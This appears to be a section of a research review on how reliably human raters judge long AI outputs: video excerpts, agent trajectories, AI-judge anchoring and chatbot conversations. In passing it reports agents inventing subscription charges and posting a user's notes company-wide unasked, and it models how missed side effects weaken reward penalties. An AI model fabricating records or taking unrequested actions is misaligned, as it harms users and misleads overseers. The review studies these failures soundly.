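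In *What Helps Denoising Can Hurt Memory*, Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected preferences over videos of 60 and 120 seconds. Raters saw five-second excerpts from the beginning, middle and end of two videos, with matching excerpts playing side by side. They chose which video kept its subject and scene more consistent with its opening and which they preferred overall, and they could declare a tie.

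The table compares how much of each video falls in the last 10 seconds with how much of the required viewing does:

| Study | Length of video | What the rater must watch | Share of the video in the last 10 seconds | Share of the viewing in the last 10 seconds |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Bian and colleagues | 30 s | Everything | 33% | 33% |
| Bian and colleagues | 240 s | First 10 s, last 10 s and at least 40 s between | 4% | Up to 17% |
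| Wang and colleagues | 50 s | Last 10 s | 20% | 100% |
| Jing and colleagues | 60 s | Three 5 s excerpts | 17% | 33% |
| Jing and colleagues | 120 s | Three 5 s excerpts | 8% | 33% |

Unless raters watched the whole video, the ending made up a larger share of what they watched than of the video itself. That would give endings extra weight in their judgments even without a recency effect.

### Excerpts put weights on time

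The weighted average used earlier for television ratings can include the choice of excerpt:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_t v_t\, w_t\, q_t}{\sum_t v_t\, w_t}$$

As before, *q* is the quality at second *t* and *w* is the weight the rater gives that second. The new term, *v*, is 1 if the rater sees that second and 0 otherwise. The researcher sets *v* before rating begins, and even a careful rater can't make up for seconds that aren't shown.

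Suppose two generators each make a 50-second video. Video A has a quality of 5 for 35 seconds and then drops to 2 for the last 15. Video B has a quality of 3 throughout. If raters weight everything they see equally, and choose between the averages according to the usual formula, the viewing rule decides the winner:

| What raters see | Average for A | Average for B | Share who choose A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
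| Last 10 seconds | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Five seconds each from beginning, middle and end | 4 | 3 | 73% |
| Whole video | 4.1 | 3 | 75% |

Both answers are valid because the two excerpt rules test different things. The last 10 seconds better indicate which generator could keep going for another minute, but someone who only wants a good 50-second video should probably choose A. It would be a mistake to collect votes on the endings and train a reward model as though people had judged the whole videos.

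This error is easier to correct than a recency effect because the researcher knows which seconds each rater saw. A developer could score only those seconds when fitting the reward model to the votes. Under a rule like the one Bian and colleagues used for four-minute videos, each rater can choose a different 40 seconds, so the software would have to record which parts each rater played.

Three excerpts come close to the whole-video average in this example because A's decline is long and steady. They work less well for brief faults. Raters see only 15 seconds of a 120-second video, so a character could vanish for half a minute and return without anyone noticing. Letting raters choose what to watch has a similar weakness. If a rater of a four-minute video watches one random 40-second stretch of the middle, the chance of seeing any part of a five-second fault well inside the middle is about 25%.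 Raters who skip around looking for faults may do better, but they may also give more attention to whatever looks odd on the progress bar.

Excerpts can also weaken a recency effect, because the rater votes sooner after seeing the opening. If the 26-second decay constant from Hamberg and de Ridder's television study applied, the first five seconds of a 120-second video would carry about 0.2% of the weight after full viewing. If the rater watched three five-second excerpts in order, the first would carry 27% and the last 40%. The exact figures are doubtful, but the opening should gain weight as long as earlier impressions fade steadily.

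### Faults that need a beginning and an end

Raters who see only the ending can't notice what has changed since the beginning, such as the number of astronauts in one of Bian and colleagues' four-minute examples. The results of Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem. They asked raters which video was better overall and which "stays cleaner and more stable over time". Raters preferred Wang and colleagues' method to a generator called Self Forcing in 83.9% of overall judgments, but in only 46.9% of judgments about stability, which is no clear preference.

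Software measurements of the full-length videos suggest why. Frames two seconds apart were more alike with Self Forcing (similarity 0.92, against 0.75 for the new method), but the new method's last 10 seconds were much more like its first 10 (0.80, against 0.49 for Self Forcing). Raters could see the short-term flicker but not the long-term change. More of them might have called the new method stable if they had also seen the openings. High similarity to the opening isn't always good, though, because a video in which nothing happens would also have it.

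The catch trials had a related problem. Each paired a normal video with one whose picture had collapsed, but on two of the six, about half of the otherwise reliable raters chose wrongly. Wang and colleagues suspect that these raters mistook the collapsed picture for a deliberate style. Raters would be less likely to make this mistake if they had watched an ordinary scene turn into that picture.

Jing and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by showing raters the opening and asking about it directly. They compared a generator called LongLive with a modified version. With ties excluded, raters preferred the modified version overall in 45.5% of judgments of 60-second videos and 82.9% of judgments of 120-second videos.

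The improvement may not be limited to the second minute, because the two tests differed in more than video length. They used different prompts, and the test of shorter videos had only 54 judgments from five people, three of whom answered jointly. The test of longer videos had 150 judgments from five people who weren't involved in the project and answered separately. An automatic measure of consistency favoured the modified version at both lengths, by 1.2 and 1.9 points out of 100.

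Votes also changed with length in the study by Bian and colleagues. Memorize-and-Generate fell from second place at 30 seconds, with 14.7% of the votes, to last at 240 seconds, with 2.1%, while Infinity-RoPE rose from last, with 5.1%, to second, with 14.1%. Most of this change probably reflects a real difference in how well the methods handle length, because Memorize-and-Generate's automatic quality score fell by eight points between the two lengths and Infinity-RoPE's fell by only three. But the prompts and the viewing rule changed along with the length, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

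A better-controlled study would have similar groups of raters judge the same long generated videos under different viewing rules. If votes on the full videos agreed with votes on three excerpts, researchers could use the excerpts with some confidence.

### One video at a time, or two?

All three studies of long videos asked raters to choose between videos. Lian and colleagues argue that it is better to show one video and ask whether it passes or fails on a specific point, such as whether people's bodies look right. They had five people label some of the same material both ways:

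| Measure | One video, pass or fail | Two videos compared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Raw agreement | 77% | 55% |

Alpha is similar to kappa, and the single-video labels were more consistent by both measures. This seems to contradict Christiano and colleagues' reason for choosing comparisons over scores. The explanation may be that raters can apply a single pass-or-fail threshold more consistently than a whole scale of scores.

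The number of possible answers may also explain part of the gap. Kappa is calculated from the raw agreement, *p*ₒ, and the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 55% for single videos and 30% for comparisons. Chance agreement is at least 50% with two possible answers and at least 33% with three, so if the figures come from one pooled calculation, the comparison task must have had at least four possible answers.

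More answers give raters more ways to disagree. If the four answers were "only the first video passes", "only the second passes", "both pass" and "neither passes", a rater could choose among them by making two separate pass-or-fail judgments. Two raters who agree on 77% of single videos would then agree on about 60% of pairs, if their disagreements about the two videos are unrelated. Chance agreement would be 31%, almost exactly what the reported figures imply, and kappa would be 0.42.

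So kappa could fall from 0.49 to 0.42, half of the gap, without raters becoming any worse at judging a video. The other half might arise because comparisons really are harder, especially when two videos are similar in quality, or because the actual answers differed from those assumed here. A fairer test would give raters two answers to choose from in both tasks.

Higher agreement also doesn't make the labels more useful. When two videos both pass but one is clearly better, pass/fail labels don't record the difference, but a comparison would. Annotators can agree because they all overlooked the same defect, such as a deformed hand.

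### Turning passes and fails into comparisons

Lian and colleagues still train their reward model on pairs, assuming that any video that passes is better than any video that fails. Three passes and two fails give six comparisons. The two videos don't have to share a prompt, so the researchers can use prompts with only one video. On videos from unfamiliar generators, reward models trained on pairs with different prompts judged bodies and physics about as accurately as those trained on pairs with the same prompt (79.5% and 79.2%).

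They also pair passes with one another and treat these pairs as ties. If the reward model scores the two videos *d* points apart, the penalty for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart. This discourages the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high scores, which a generator could learn to exploit. Lian and colleagues don't treat two failing videos as a tie, because one may be much worse than the other.

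This approach would work poorly for long videos because few of them would pass. Suppose each five-second stretch has a 90% chance of being free of faults, independently of the others, and a single fault fails the whole video. Then 90% of five-second videos pass, but only 28% of one-minute videos and 0.6% of four-minute videos. Nearly every pair of four-minute videos would consist of two fails, and the method can't use such pairs. Raters would have to label shorter stretches or accept some faults, which would require a rule for how many are too many.

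Comparisons avoid that problem, though raters have to remember more. Having raters choose the best of five videos, as Bian and colleagues did, saves time. If each video takes a minute to watch, five minutes of viewing gives four comparisons, one between the winner and each of the other videos. Showing those four pairs separately would take eight minutes. However, the four comparisons all depend on one decision, and they don't show how the losing videos rank against each other.

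### Separate scores for picture, motion and prompt

Many researchers ask for several judgments of each video because a video can be sharp but nearly motionless, or lively but unrelated to its prompt. Lian and colleagues ask whether subjects keep a plausible form, whether movement obeys physics, and whether the video matches the prompt. Zhang and colleagues separate visual quality, match to the prompt, and whether the content makes physical and everyday sense. For their test set, human experts scored 250 videos on all three.

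Separate scores help most when improving one quality harms another. Wang and colleagues tested a technique called history guidance on a video generator, and it reduced an automatic motion score from 29.7 to 0.8 out of 100. The nearly motionless videos received a higher smoothness score than those from any other method tried on that generator. A reward model trained only on smoothness would reward the generator for making nearly motionless videos.

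Even a combined score that includes motion can mislead. In one test by Jing and colleagues, an overall quality score rose by 1.27 points, but 1.01 of those points came from increased motion. Someone who saw only the total might think the picture had become much sharper.

However, human raters may not judge these qualities separately. Jing and colleagues told raters to base their overall preference on the picture, the motion and the match to the prompt, and asked about consistency separately. In the 120-second test, the answers were almost identical, with 83.5% favouring the modified version for consistency and 82.9% favouring it overall. The modified version may have been better in both respects, but raters might also have decided which video they liked and given the same answer twice.

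In the study by Wang and colleagues, raters' overall judgments differed from their judgments about stability. Besides the split over Self Forcing, raters chose the new method over SkyReels-V2 in 42.7% of overall judgments but only 21.0% of stability judgments. SkyReels-V2's videos played at 24 frames a second and the others at 16, so some raters may have been responding to smoother playback.

One fault can also lower several scores. If a dog's legs merge while it runs, a rater might mark down the picture, the physics and the match to the prompt. Adding the scores would count the same fault three times. Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in AI judges and reduce it by giving each quality its own checklist. Human raters could use similar instructions, with an example showing which score each common fault should lower.

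Their checklist for physical and everyday sense also adjusts for busy videos, which offer more chances to find something wrong. The score for each person, object or action is the share of its checks that it passes, and the video's score is the average of these, with important items weighted more. In a video with 10 equally important items and four checks each, one failed check lowers that item's score to 75% and the whole video's score to 97.5%. This is fair to long videos with many characters, but it means that a single serious fault barely lowers the score. If the hero's face changes halfway through, most viewers would probably take off more than 2.5%.

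### Marking where and when a fault happens

Separate scores show what kind of fault a rater saw, but not where it was. A rater could instead pause the video, draw a box around a distorted hand, and mark when the distortion begins and ends. The reward model then doesn't have to infer which moment caused a low rating. If a two-second fault lowers a 50-second video's score by 2 points, splitting the penalty evenly would subtract 0.04 points from every second. With the marks, the whole penalty can be assigned to the two bad seconds, at 1 point each.

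Marks also let raters report a fault without deciding how much it matters. Raters tend to neglect how long a fault lasts when they give an overall rating, but start and end times record this directly. The developer can then choose whether to penalize 20 seconds of blur twice as much as 10.

If a character's face changes between second 3 and second 41, the rater needs to mark the face at both times and link the two marks. A single box around the later face would train the reward model to score that face lower, even in a video where the character had it from the start.

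Gradual drift is harder still because it has no obvious start. One rater might mark blur from second 12 to second 16, and another from second 13 to second 18. Both saw the same fault, but their marks overlap for only three of the six seconds that either rater marked, so their agreement is 50%. A slider probably suits such faults better.

An unmarked stretch of video is ambiguous too. It could be good, the rater could have missed a fault, or the rater might never have watched it. If each rater has a 60% chance of spotting a fault, independently of the others, three raters will all miss it 6% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others too. Developers should at least record which parts each rater played, and leave unwatched parts blank instead of counting them as faultless.

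### Do raters of generated video favour the ending?

None of these five studies measured a recency effect, and one can't be inferred from their results. Wang and colleagues showed raters only the ending. The other two studies of long videos included the beginning, but drift usually makes the ending worse than what came before. If a video with a poor ending loses, raters may have given the ending extra weight, or the ending may have been bad enough for the video to lose even if they weighted all parts equally.

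Researchers could avoid this problem by moving the same fault to a different part of the clip, as Aldridge and colleagues did with television. They could blur 10 seconds near the beginning of one copy of a sharp one-minute video and 10 seconds near the end of another, then ask different people to rate each copy. The blurred scenes should be equally important to the story, or researchers should use several videos so that such differences average out.

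Studies that show raters three excerpts could run a test that needs even fewer resources. Half of the raters would see the beginning, middle and end in that order, and the other half would see them in reverse, with labels showing where each excerpt came from. If raters gave more weight to whichever excerpt they saw last, that would be a recency effect. If they gave more weight to the end of the video in both orders, they would be doing so for some other reason, perhaps because the ending hints at what the generator would produce next.

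## How reliably can people judge an agent's trajectory?

Raters mostly agree on whether an agent completed its task, but they often disagree about where a failed attempt first went wrong. In reward learning, raters usually have to judge which of two trajectories is better. Agreeing on whether each agent succeeded only partly answers that question, because two agents can reach the same result through different actions, and one may have done harm along the way.

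### Did the agent succeed?

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) collected 931 trajectories of AI agents operating Android phones. Nine graduate students labelled them as successes or failures, with two to four judging each trajectory independently. The students could play each trajectory as a video, step through the screenshots, and read the agent's reasoning. Pairs of raters agreed 88.4% of the time on average. The paper also cites an earlier study of web agents that found 89.3% agreement for one agent on one set of tasks.

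About 53% of the phone trajectories were successes, so two people guessing in those proportions would agree half the time. Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.77. If all raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, each is right about 94% of the time.

Agreement was similar for longer tasks on a desktop computer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, built a test called OS-RecoveryEval from trajectories that average about 60 steps. Ten graduate students in AI marked every item on a task's checklist as a pass or a fail, and the agent succeeded only if it passed them all. For three agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the trajectories:

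| Agent | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 |

Kappa is a better measure than raw agreement here because OpenCUA-72B completed only about 5% of its tasks. Two raters who each labeled a random 95% of its attempts as failures would agree about 90% of the time.

Even small errors in success labels may matter in training. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents with rewards from either a program that checks the phone's state or one of three AI judges. The program's verdicts matched human labels 94.6% of the time, and the AI judges' matched 92.2%, 88.8% and 88.8%. The resulting agents reached best success rates of 54.6%, 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9%, respectively. The same program scored the finished agents, which probably favoured the one trained on it. But among the agents trained with AI judges, the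 one with the most accurate judge also did best.

Success can be harder to establish than these figures suggest. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators recorded 850 demonstrations of computer tasks, each meant to be correct. The benchmark's trajectories have a median of 121 steps. After two rounds of review and arbitration, the researchers dropped 327 demonstrations (38%) because nobody could resolve the reviewers' concerns about them. Some demonstrators presumably made mistakes, and some reviewers may have been too strict. The researchers didn't collect independent verdicts from several raters, so there is no agreement figure to compare with the others.

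### Where did it first go wrong?

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on this question. It contains 1,140 failed trajectories with a median length of 145 steps. The tasks include repairing software, planning trips and using websites. Teams of agents with different roles, such as planning or checking the work, attempted most of them.

Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agents never repaired, and named the role responsible. They had the task, the full record and the result of an official test, so they knew the attempt had failed.

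More than one student labelled 294 of the trajectories, which gives 310 pairs of answers:

| Pairs of raters | Number | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 310 | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Blamed the same role | 205 | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
| Blamed different roles | 105 | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |

Of the 185 pairs of raters who chose different steps, only 31 picked steps within five of each other. When raters blamed different roles, their chosen steps were typically 42 apart. They seem to have explained the failure differently.

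One of the trajectories shows how this can happen. A user wanted a three-day trip for at most $1,200. At step 73, the accommodation agent began recording nightly prices as totals for two nights, so it listed the place the team eventually booked at $317 instead of $634. Another agent checked the budget and approved it. The manager later corrected a mistake in the food budget but not the lodging price. Flights and lodging alone came to $1,230.

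The final label is step 73, where the misreading first appears. But a rater could reasonably pick step 74, which recorded the place the team booked. Another might blame the agent whose job was to check the budget, although the rules exclude steps that only pass an earlier error along. The search results also didn't label the prices as per night, so a rater who didn't know they were might not find the error at all.

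Practice may improve agreement. The students chose the same step in only 24.7% of pairs on 100 trial trajectories, compared with 40.3% later. The trial set contained different trajectories, which could also explain the improvement.

Noisy labels can still be good enough for comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues used the 294 trajectories to compare six AI methods for finding the faulty step. They then repeated the comparison 10,000 times, replacing the final labels with answers from randomly chosen students. Each time, the same method was best at finding the exact step. A developer should still hesitate to penalise a particular step just because one rater chose it.

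### Should developers ask for outcomes or causes?

The 88.4% for judging success and the 40.3% for identifying the faulty step aren't directly comparable, because the first question has two possible answers and the second typically has about 145. Two people picking steps at random would hardly ever agree, so the figures don't show that people are twice as good at judging success.

The agents, tasks, raters and trajectories also differed. About half of the phone trajectories were successes and only 1.3% had more than 48 screenshots, whereas every trajectory in LongRCA Bench was a failure and most were much longer. A fair comparison would have the same people answer both questions about the same trajectories. Hu and colleagues' raters marked both the outcome and the decisive error, but the kappa values above cover only the outcome.

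Causes seem harder to identify. The students in LongRCA Bench already knew the outcome and had AI-written summaries to help them navigate, yet more than a third of pairs were over 20 steps apart. Raters also have more to judge, because calling an error decisive means judging what would have happened without it, much as the regret model assumes that raters know the best available behaviour.

If a developer only wants to know whether an agent finished its task, it makes sense to ask raters only that. Asking them which step caused the outcome is worth the extra work if the developer will use the answer to reward or penalise individual steps. In that case, several raters should label each trajectory. If some blame step 20 for a failure and others blame step 62, splitting the penalty between the two steps is safer than trusting whichever rater answered first.

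### Which of two trajectories is better?

The raters in these studies judged one trajectory at a time. AgentHorizon contains pairs of similar instructions, but no rater had to say which of two recordings they preferred. The success figures are therefore only indirect evidence of how well people would compare whole trajectories.

Success decides a comparison only if one attempt succeeded and the other failed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p*, two independent attempts have different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is about half of all pairs for the phone agents taken together, about 10% for OpenCUA-72B, which completed 5% of its desktop tasks, and about a quarter for GPT 5.5, which completed 85% of the same tasks.

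When both attempts succeed or both fail, raters have to compare something else, such as speed, side effects, or how close a failed attempt came. People may reasonably disagree about how much these matter, so they would probably agree less often than they do about success. This affects very good agents as much as very poor ones, because either kind of agent gets the same outcome on most attempts.

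When two attempts have different outcomes, raters' comparisons should be fairly reliable. If a rater judges each attempt correctly 94% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the rater gets both outcomes right in 88% of pairs. In about 11%, the two attempts look equally good or equally bad to the rater, and in fewer than 1% the rater gets them the wrong way round. The mistakes may not be independent, because a confusing task might mislead a rater about both attempts. But seeing the attempts side by side can also reveal a difference that neither shows alone.

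### Does agreement fall as trajectories get longer?

LongRCA Bench reports results by trajectory length, but for AI methods instead of human raters. The best method found the labelled step in 34.8% of trajectories with up to 63 steps. In the four groups of longer trajectories, its accuracy ranged from 18.5% to 23.6%, with no steady decline as length increased. The groups contain different mixtures of tasks, so length may not explain the lower accuracy.

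Comparisons within a single kind of task are more informative. On tasks involving online services, the best method's success rate fell from 41.7% on the third of trajectories with the least text to 11.1% on the third with the most. On travel planning, success fell only from 21.5% to 17.5%. The number of steps after the error had no consistent effect.

Something similar may be true of people. Students typically took 30 to 40 minutes per trajectory, or about 15 seconds per step at the median length. That is enough time to check a mouse click but not to read a long page of search results. Zhang and colleagues could test this by grouping the 310 pairs of human answers by trajectory length and amount of text, separately for each kind of task.

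### How agents differ from television

An agent's mistake, unlike blur on a television, may look normal at the time, as it did when the coding agent wrote its website in the wrong folder. In OS-RecoveryEval, over four-fifths of failures began with a mistake in perceiving, planning or ending the task, rather than a slip such as a misplaced click. These mistakes spread unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became apparent only at the final step.

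In one case, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skipped seven real automatic payments at step 14 and made up charges instead. Fifty steps later, the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post for a professional network.

Another difference is that a program can often check the outcome of an agent's work. It can check whether an alarm is set for seven o'clock, for example, but it can't prove that a picture looks good. In Wang and colleagues' study, the checking program rejected about 13% of the attempts that people had accepted, though people may have accepted some of those by mistake. Such programs are much harder to write when many results would be acceptable, as with a logo or a report. Where they work, raters can spend their time on what the agent did along the way.

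Sometimes the ending matters most. If an agent tries two bad fixes for a program, undoes them and then finds one that works, the user gets a working program. A rater with a strong recency effect would judge this trajectory accurately, because they would give little weight to mistakes that no longer matter.

How much the ending reveals depends on the task. Given only the instruction and the last screenshot, AI judges matched the human verdict on 80.5% to 85.5% of the phone trajectories. In a similar test on AgentHorizon, an AI judge scored 49.1%, about the same as guessing. These tests show roughly how much useful evidence the last screen contains, but they don't measure how people behave.

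AgentHorizon is an extreme case by design, because its failures are harder to notice than ordinary ones such as crashes and loops. Lù and colleagues had people record demonstrations for two similar instructions and then swapped the recordings, so each failure competently carries out a slightly different request. In one 115-step recording, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon. They then coloured and exported the logo as requested, and the result looked finished.

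### A good ending that hides a harmful route

AgentHorizon classes some failures as "bad side effects". In these, the agent achieves the goal but also takes an unrequested action that causes cost, risk or exposure. In one recording, someone updates a project board as instructed, then makes an unrequested post to a channel that everyone in the organisation can read. One AI judge accepted the recording as a success because the requested work was done.

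A simplified example shows how this could affect a reward model. Suppose a user asks for an update to a project board. Agents A and B both make the update, but at step 40 B also posts the user's notes to the whole company. B then returns to the board and writes a slightly clearer summary than A's.

Say that finishing the task is worth 3 points, the clearer summary 0.5, and the company-wide post −4. A's total is 3 and B's is −0.5. By the usual formula, a rater who sees everything prefers A 97% of the time. A rater who misses the post compares 3 with 3.5 and prefers A only 38% of the time. If the reward model has already learned the value of a clear summary from other comparisons, the penalty it learns for the post depends on how many raters notice it:

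| Raters who notice the post | Share who choose A | Penalty the reward model learns |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 97% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 67% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 0% | 38% | 0 |

If half of the raters notice, most still choose A, so the data would look reliable. But the policy would learn to post to the whole company whenever doing so improved the result by more than 1.2 points, when only an improvement of more than 4 points would justify it.

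It would help to ask raters separately whether the agent did anything the user hadn't requested, which would give them a reason to look at the middle of a trajectory that ended well. Giving the ending less weight wouldn't help, because these raters never saw the post or didn't realise it was a problem.

### What happens when an AI model reads the trajectory first?

Looking through the middle of a trajectory takes time, so some researchers have an AI model review it first. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), AI judges flagged steps that seemed wrong and explained why. Three professional data scientists, each with more than ten years of experience, then checked the flags while viewing the whole trajectory beside the AI judge's comments. For each flagged step, they decided whether the AI judge had the right step and a good explanation, the right step but a poor explanation,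 or no good reason to flag it.

Labelling took about 20 minutes per trajectory for customer-service agents and about 30 for agents that wrote data-analysis code. The three labellers agreed closely on the 15 trajectories they all labelled, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.78.

Other kinds of review took longer. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours per trajectory for a well-known set of software-repair tasks. In AgentHorizon, the first review averaged 1.7 hours per recording and the second 1.2 hours. A 90-minute session would fit three or four of Counsel's trajectories but not an average first review in AgentHorizon. Because the tasks differed so much, these figures don't show how much time the AI judges saved.

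The drawback of this method is that people check only what the AI judge flagged. Pisupati and colleagues chose this to keep the work manageable. Their raters could remove false alarms, but they weren't asked to search for errors the AI judges had missed.

An AI verdict may also anchor raters, keeping their answers close to that verdict. Making an early judgment can change people's later ones, and seeing someone else's judgment might do the same. Anchoring could partly explain the alpha of 0.78, since all three people read the same comments before answering.

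*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by hiding the AI judge's verdicts from the human raters. The study covered 225 trajectories of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks and looked for "hallucinations", defined as claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role doesn't support. The AI judge found hallucinations in 79.1% of trajectories and the raters found them in 68.3%. Agreement between the AI judge and the raters, measured by kappa, was only 0.456.

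The reported counts imply that the AI judge flagged about 36 trajectories that people cleared and missed 12 that people flagged. If people had checked only the trajectories the judge flagged, they would have missed those 12, or 8% of all the trajectories they found faulty.

Anchoring could have made the results look better than they were. If raters had seen the AI judge's verdict first and adopted it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the share of trajectories they flagged would have risen from 68% to 74%, and kappa from 0.46 to 0.70. The AI judge would have looked much more accurate only because raters were copying it.

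A neutral summary seems safer than a verdict. LongRCA Bench instructed an AI model to describe what the agents did in each part of the trajectory without saying what caused the failure. Students used these summaries to navigate but had to support their answers with the original record. Even a neutral summary has to leave things out, though. Describing step 73 of the travel case as "recorded places to stay" would be accurate but would give no hint of the wrong price.

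Researchers could directly test the effect of AI help by giving the same trajectories to three groups of raters: one with no help, one with a neutral AI summary, and one with AI verdicts, some of them deliberately wrong. The time each group took would show how much work the AI saves, and the number of wrong verdicts that raters accepted would show how strongly it anchors them.

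## What changes when the long output is a conversation or a document?

A video plays at the same speed for everyone, but a reader can slow down, skip ahead, go back or stop. People who compare AI answers often skip words near the end, so the beginning may count for more than it would in a video. In conversations, however, two studies found that the last turns counted most. Raters agree more when they judge a long text in pieces, but every piece can pass while the whole has a serious fault.

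### Where readers stop

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read while comparing 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three raters per pair. The software blurred the text, and raters moved the mouse over words to reveal them. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. These weren't long texts. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words together.

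Raters may have stopped reading an answer because it was already clearly worse. Skimming also didn't visibly reduce agreement, since raters who agreed had revealed 58% of the words and those who disagreed had revealed 57%. But three raters who all stop early can agree and still miss the same fault in the last paragraph.

In 54% of trials, raters also went back to something they had already read. They reread the answer they chose more often (38% of the time) than the one they rejected (25%), and 74% of those who reread anything finished on their chosen answer. This makes recency hard to study in reading. In a video experiment, the researcher decides what comes last, but a reader may look at an answer last because they already prefer it.

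Longer answers seem to shift attention further towards the beginning. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track where 59 people looked while they questioned chatbots and rated the answers. People soon reached the end of short answers and went back over the text, but they spent more of their time on the early part of longer ones. Some stopped partway, and some barely read the answer at all. Raters in general may read even less, because the study excluded 24 other people after checks that included how much of the text they had looked at.

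With video excerpts, the researcher usually knows which parts each rater saw. People rating a conversation or document choose which parts to read, and most rating software probably doesn't record their choices. Suppose a quarter of raters stop halfway through a report, while the rest finish it and give the second half twice the weight of the first. The average weight on the first half is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 0.5. A developer who estimated one set of weights for the whole group would wrongly conclude that raters weight the two halves equally.

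### Early and late turns

Someone taking part in a conversation can't skip ahead. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a chatbot, mark each of its six replies, and rate the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The marks for later replies predicted the final rating more strongly. The researchers suggest a recency effect, but the first replies were mostly greetings, which are hard to judge. Marks for them would therefore predict less even if raters weighted every reply equally.

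Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, asked outsiders to read 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five raters judged three replies from each conversation and then the whole conversation. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall rating more than earlier turns did. This may be reasonable, because someone who ends the conversation with a film to watch has what they wanted.

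Both studies asked for ratings along the way, and the belief-adjustment model predicts a recency effect when people answer step by step. The results may therefore not apply to someone who reads a transcript straight through and gives one judgment at the end.

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) analysed about 2,100 conversations that users had rated only once, at the end. Users tolerated a first reply that was slightly off the point, but satisfaction fell once it strayed too far. Satisfaction also depended on whether the assistant recovered from a bad start and whether the conversation broke down after a good one. Fixed weights for each turn can't represent these patterns, just as they can't represent a peak effect.

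*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a test of chatbots in long conversations, cites Gooding and Grefenstette as evidence that early turns matter disproportionately. Its scoring formula can weight the first two turns differently from the rest, but in the main test all ten turns have the same weight of 0.1.

### Rating replies, conversations or pairs

Smith, Hsu and colleagues also compared several ways of collecting judgments. They expected one chatbot to be the best, and measured how often it beat three others when raters judged which they would prefer to talk to:

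| What the best chatbot was compared with | Choose between two replies at every turn | Compare two finished conversations | Mark each reply of one chatbot | Rate one whole conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same chatbot with shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A smaller chatbot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A chatbot without training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best in every comparison. Having raters choose at every turn worked best for comparisons with the chatbot that had no conversation training, probably because a nonsensical reply is obvious during a chat. The side-by-side methods gave much larger differences when one chatbot wrote longer replies. Smith, Hsu and colleagues treat a higher win rate as a sign of a more sensitive method, but seeing the replies together may also encourage raters to prefer longer ones even when they are no better.

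The result also depends on how the turns are combined. Against the chatbot with shorter replies, the best chatbot won 67% of individual turns after the first. The table gives 74% because it counts each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more turns. Another drawback for long conversations is that the reply the rater picks becomes part of the chat. The conversation therefore mixes replies from two chatbots, and raters can't use it to judge whether either one would contradict itself over time.

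Comparing finished conversations keeps each chatbot's replies together, but raters have to read both conversations. In this study, a comparison took a little over a minute on average, including writing a reason. Two conversations with crowdworkers contained 24 messages in total, which leaves less than three seconds per message, so some raters must have skimmed.

Those chatbots are long out of date, and much of the newer work on this question uses AI judges. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that average scores for single turns closely tracked scores for whole conversations about mental health. But the AI judge scored each reply with only the user's previous message for context, so it couldn't have detected a reply that contradicted advice from ten turns earlier. The averages could still match well if such contradictions were rare. *TurnWise*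 (2026) also uses an AI judge, comparing a model's replies within a conversation with its replies to equivalent single prompts. It concludes that conversational ability is distinct from the ability to answer one prompt well.

Human ratings collected by Siro and colleagues suggest the same. Ratings of single replies explained 58% of the variation in overall ratings, ratings of qualities of the whole conversation explained 83%, and the two together explained 84%. The true gap between the two kinds of rating is probably smaller, because raters judged only three replies per conversation and gave the overall rating together with the other whole-conversation ratings.

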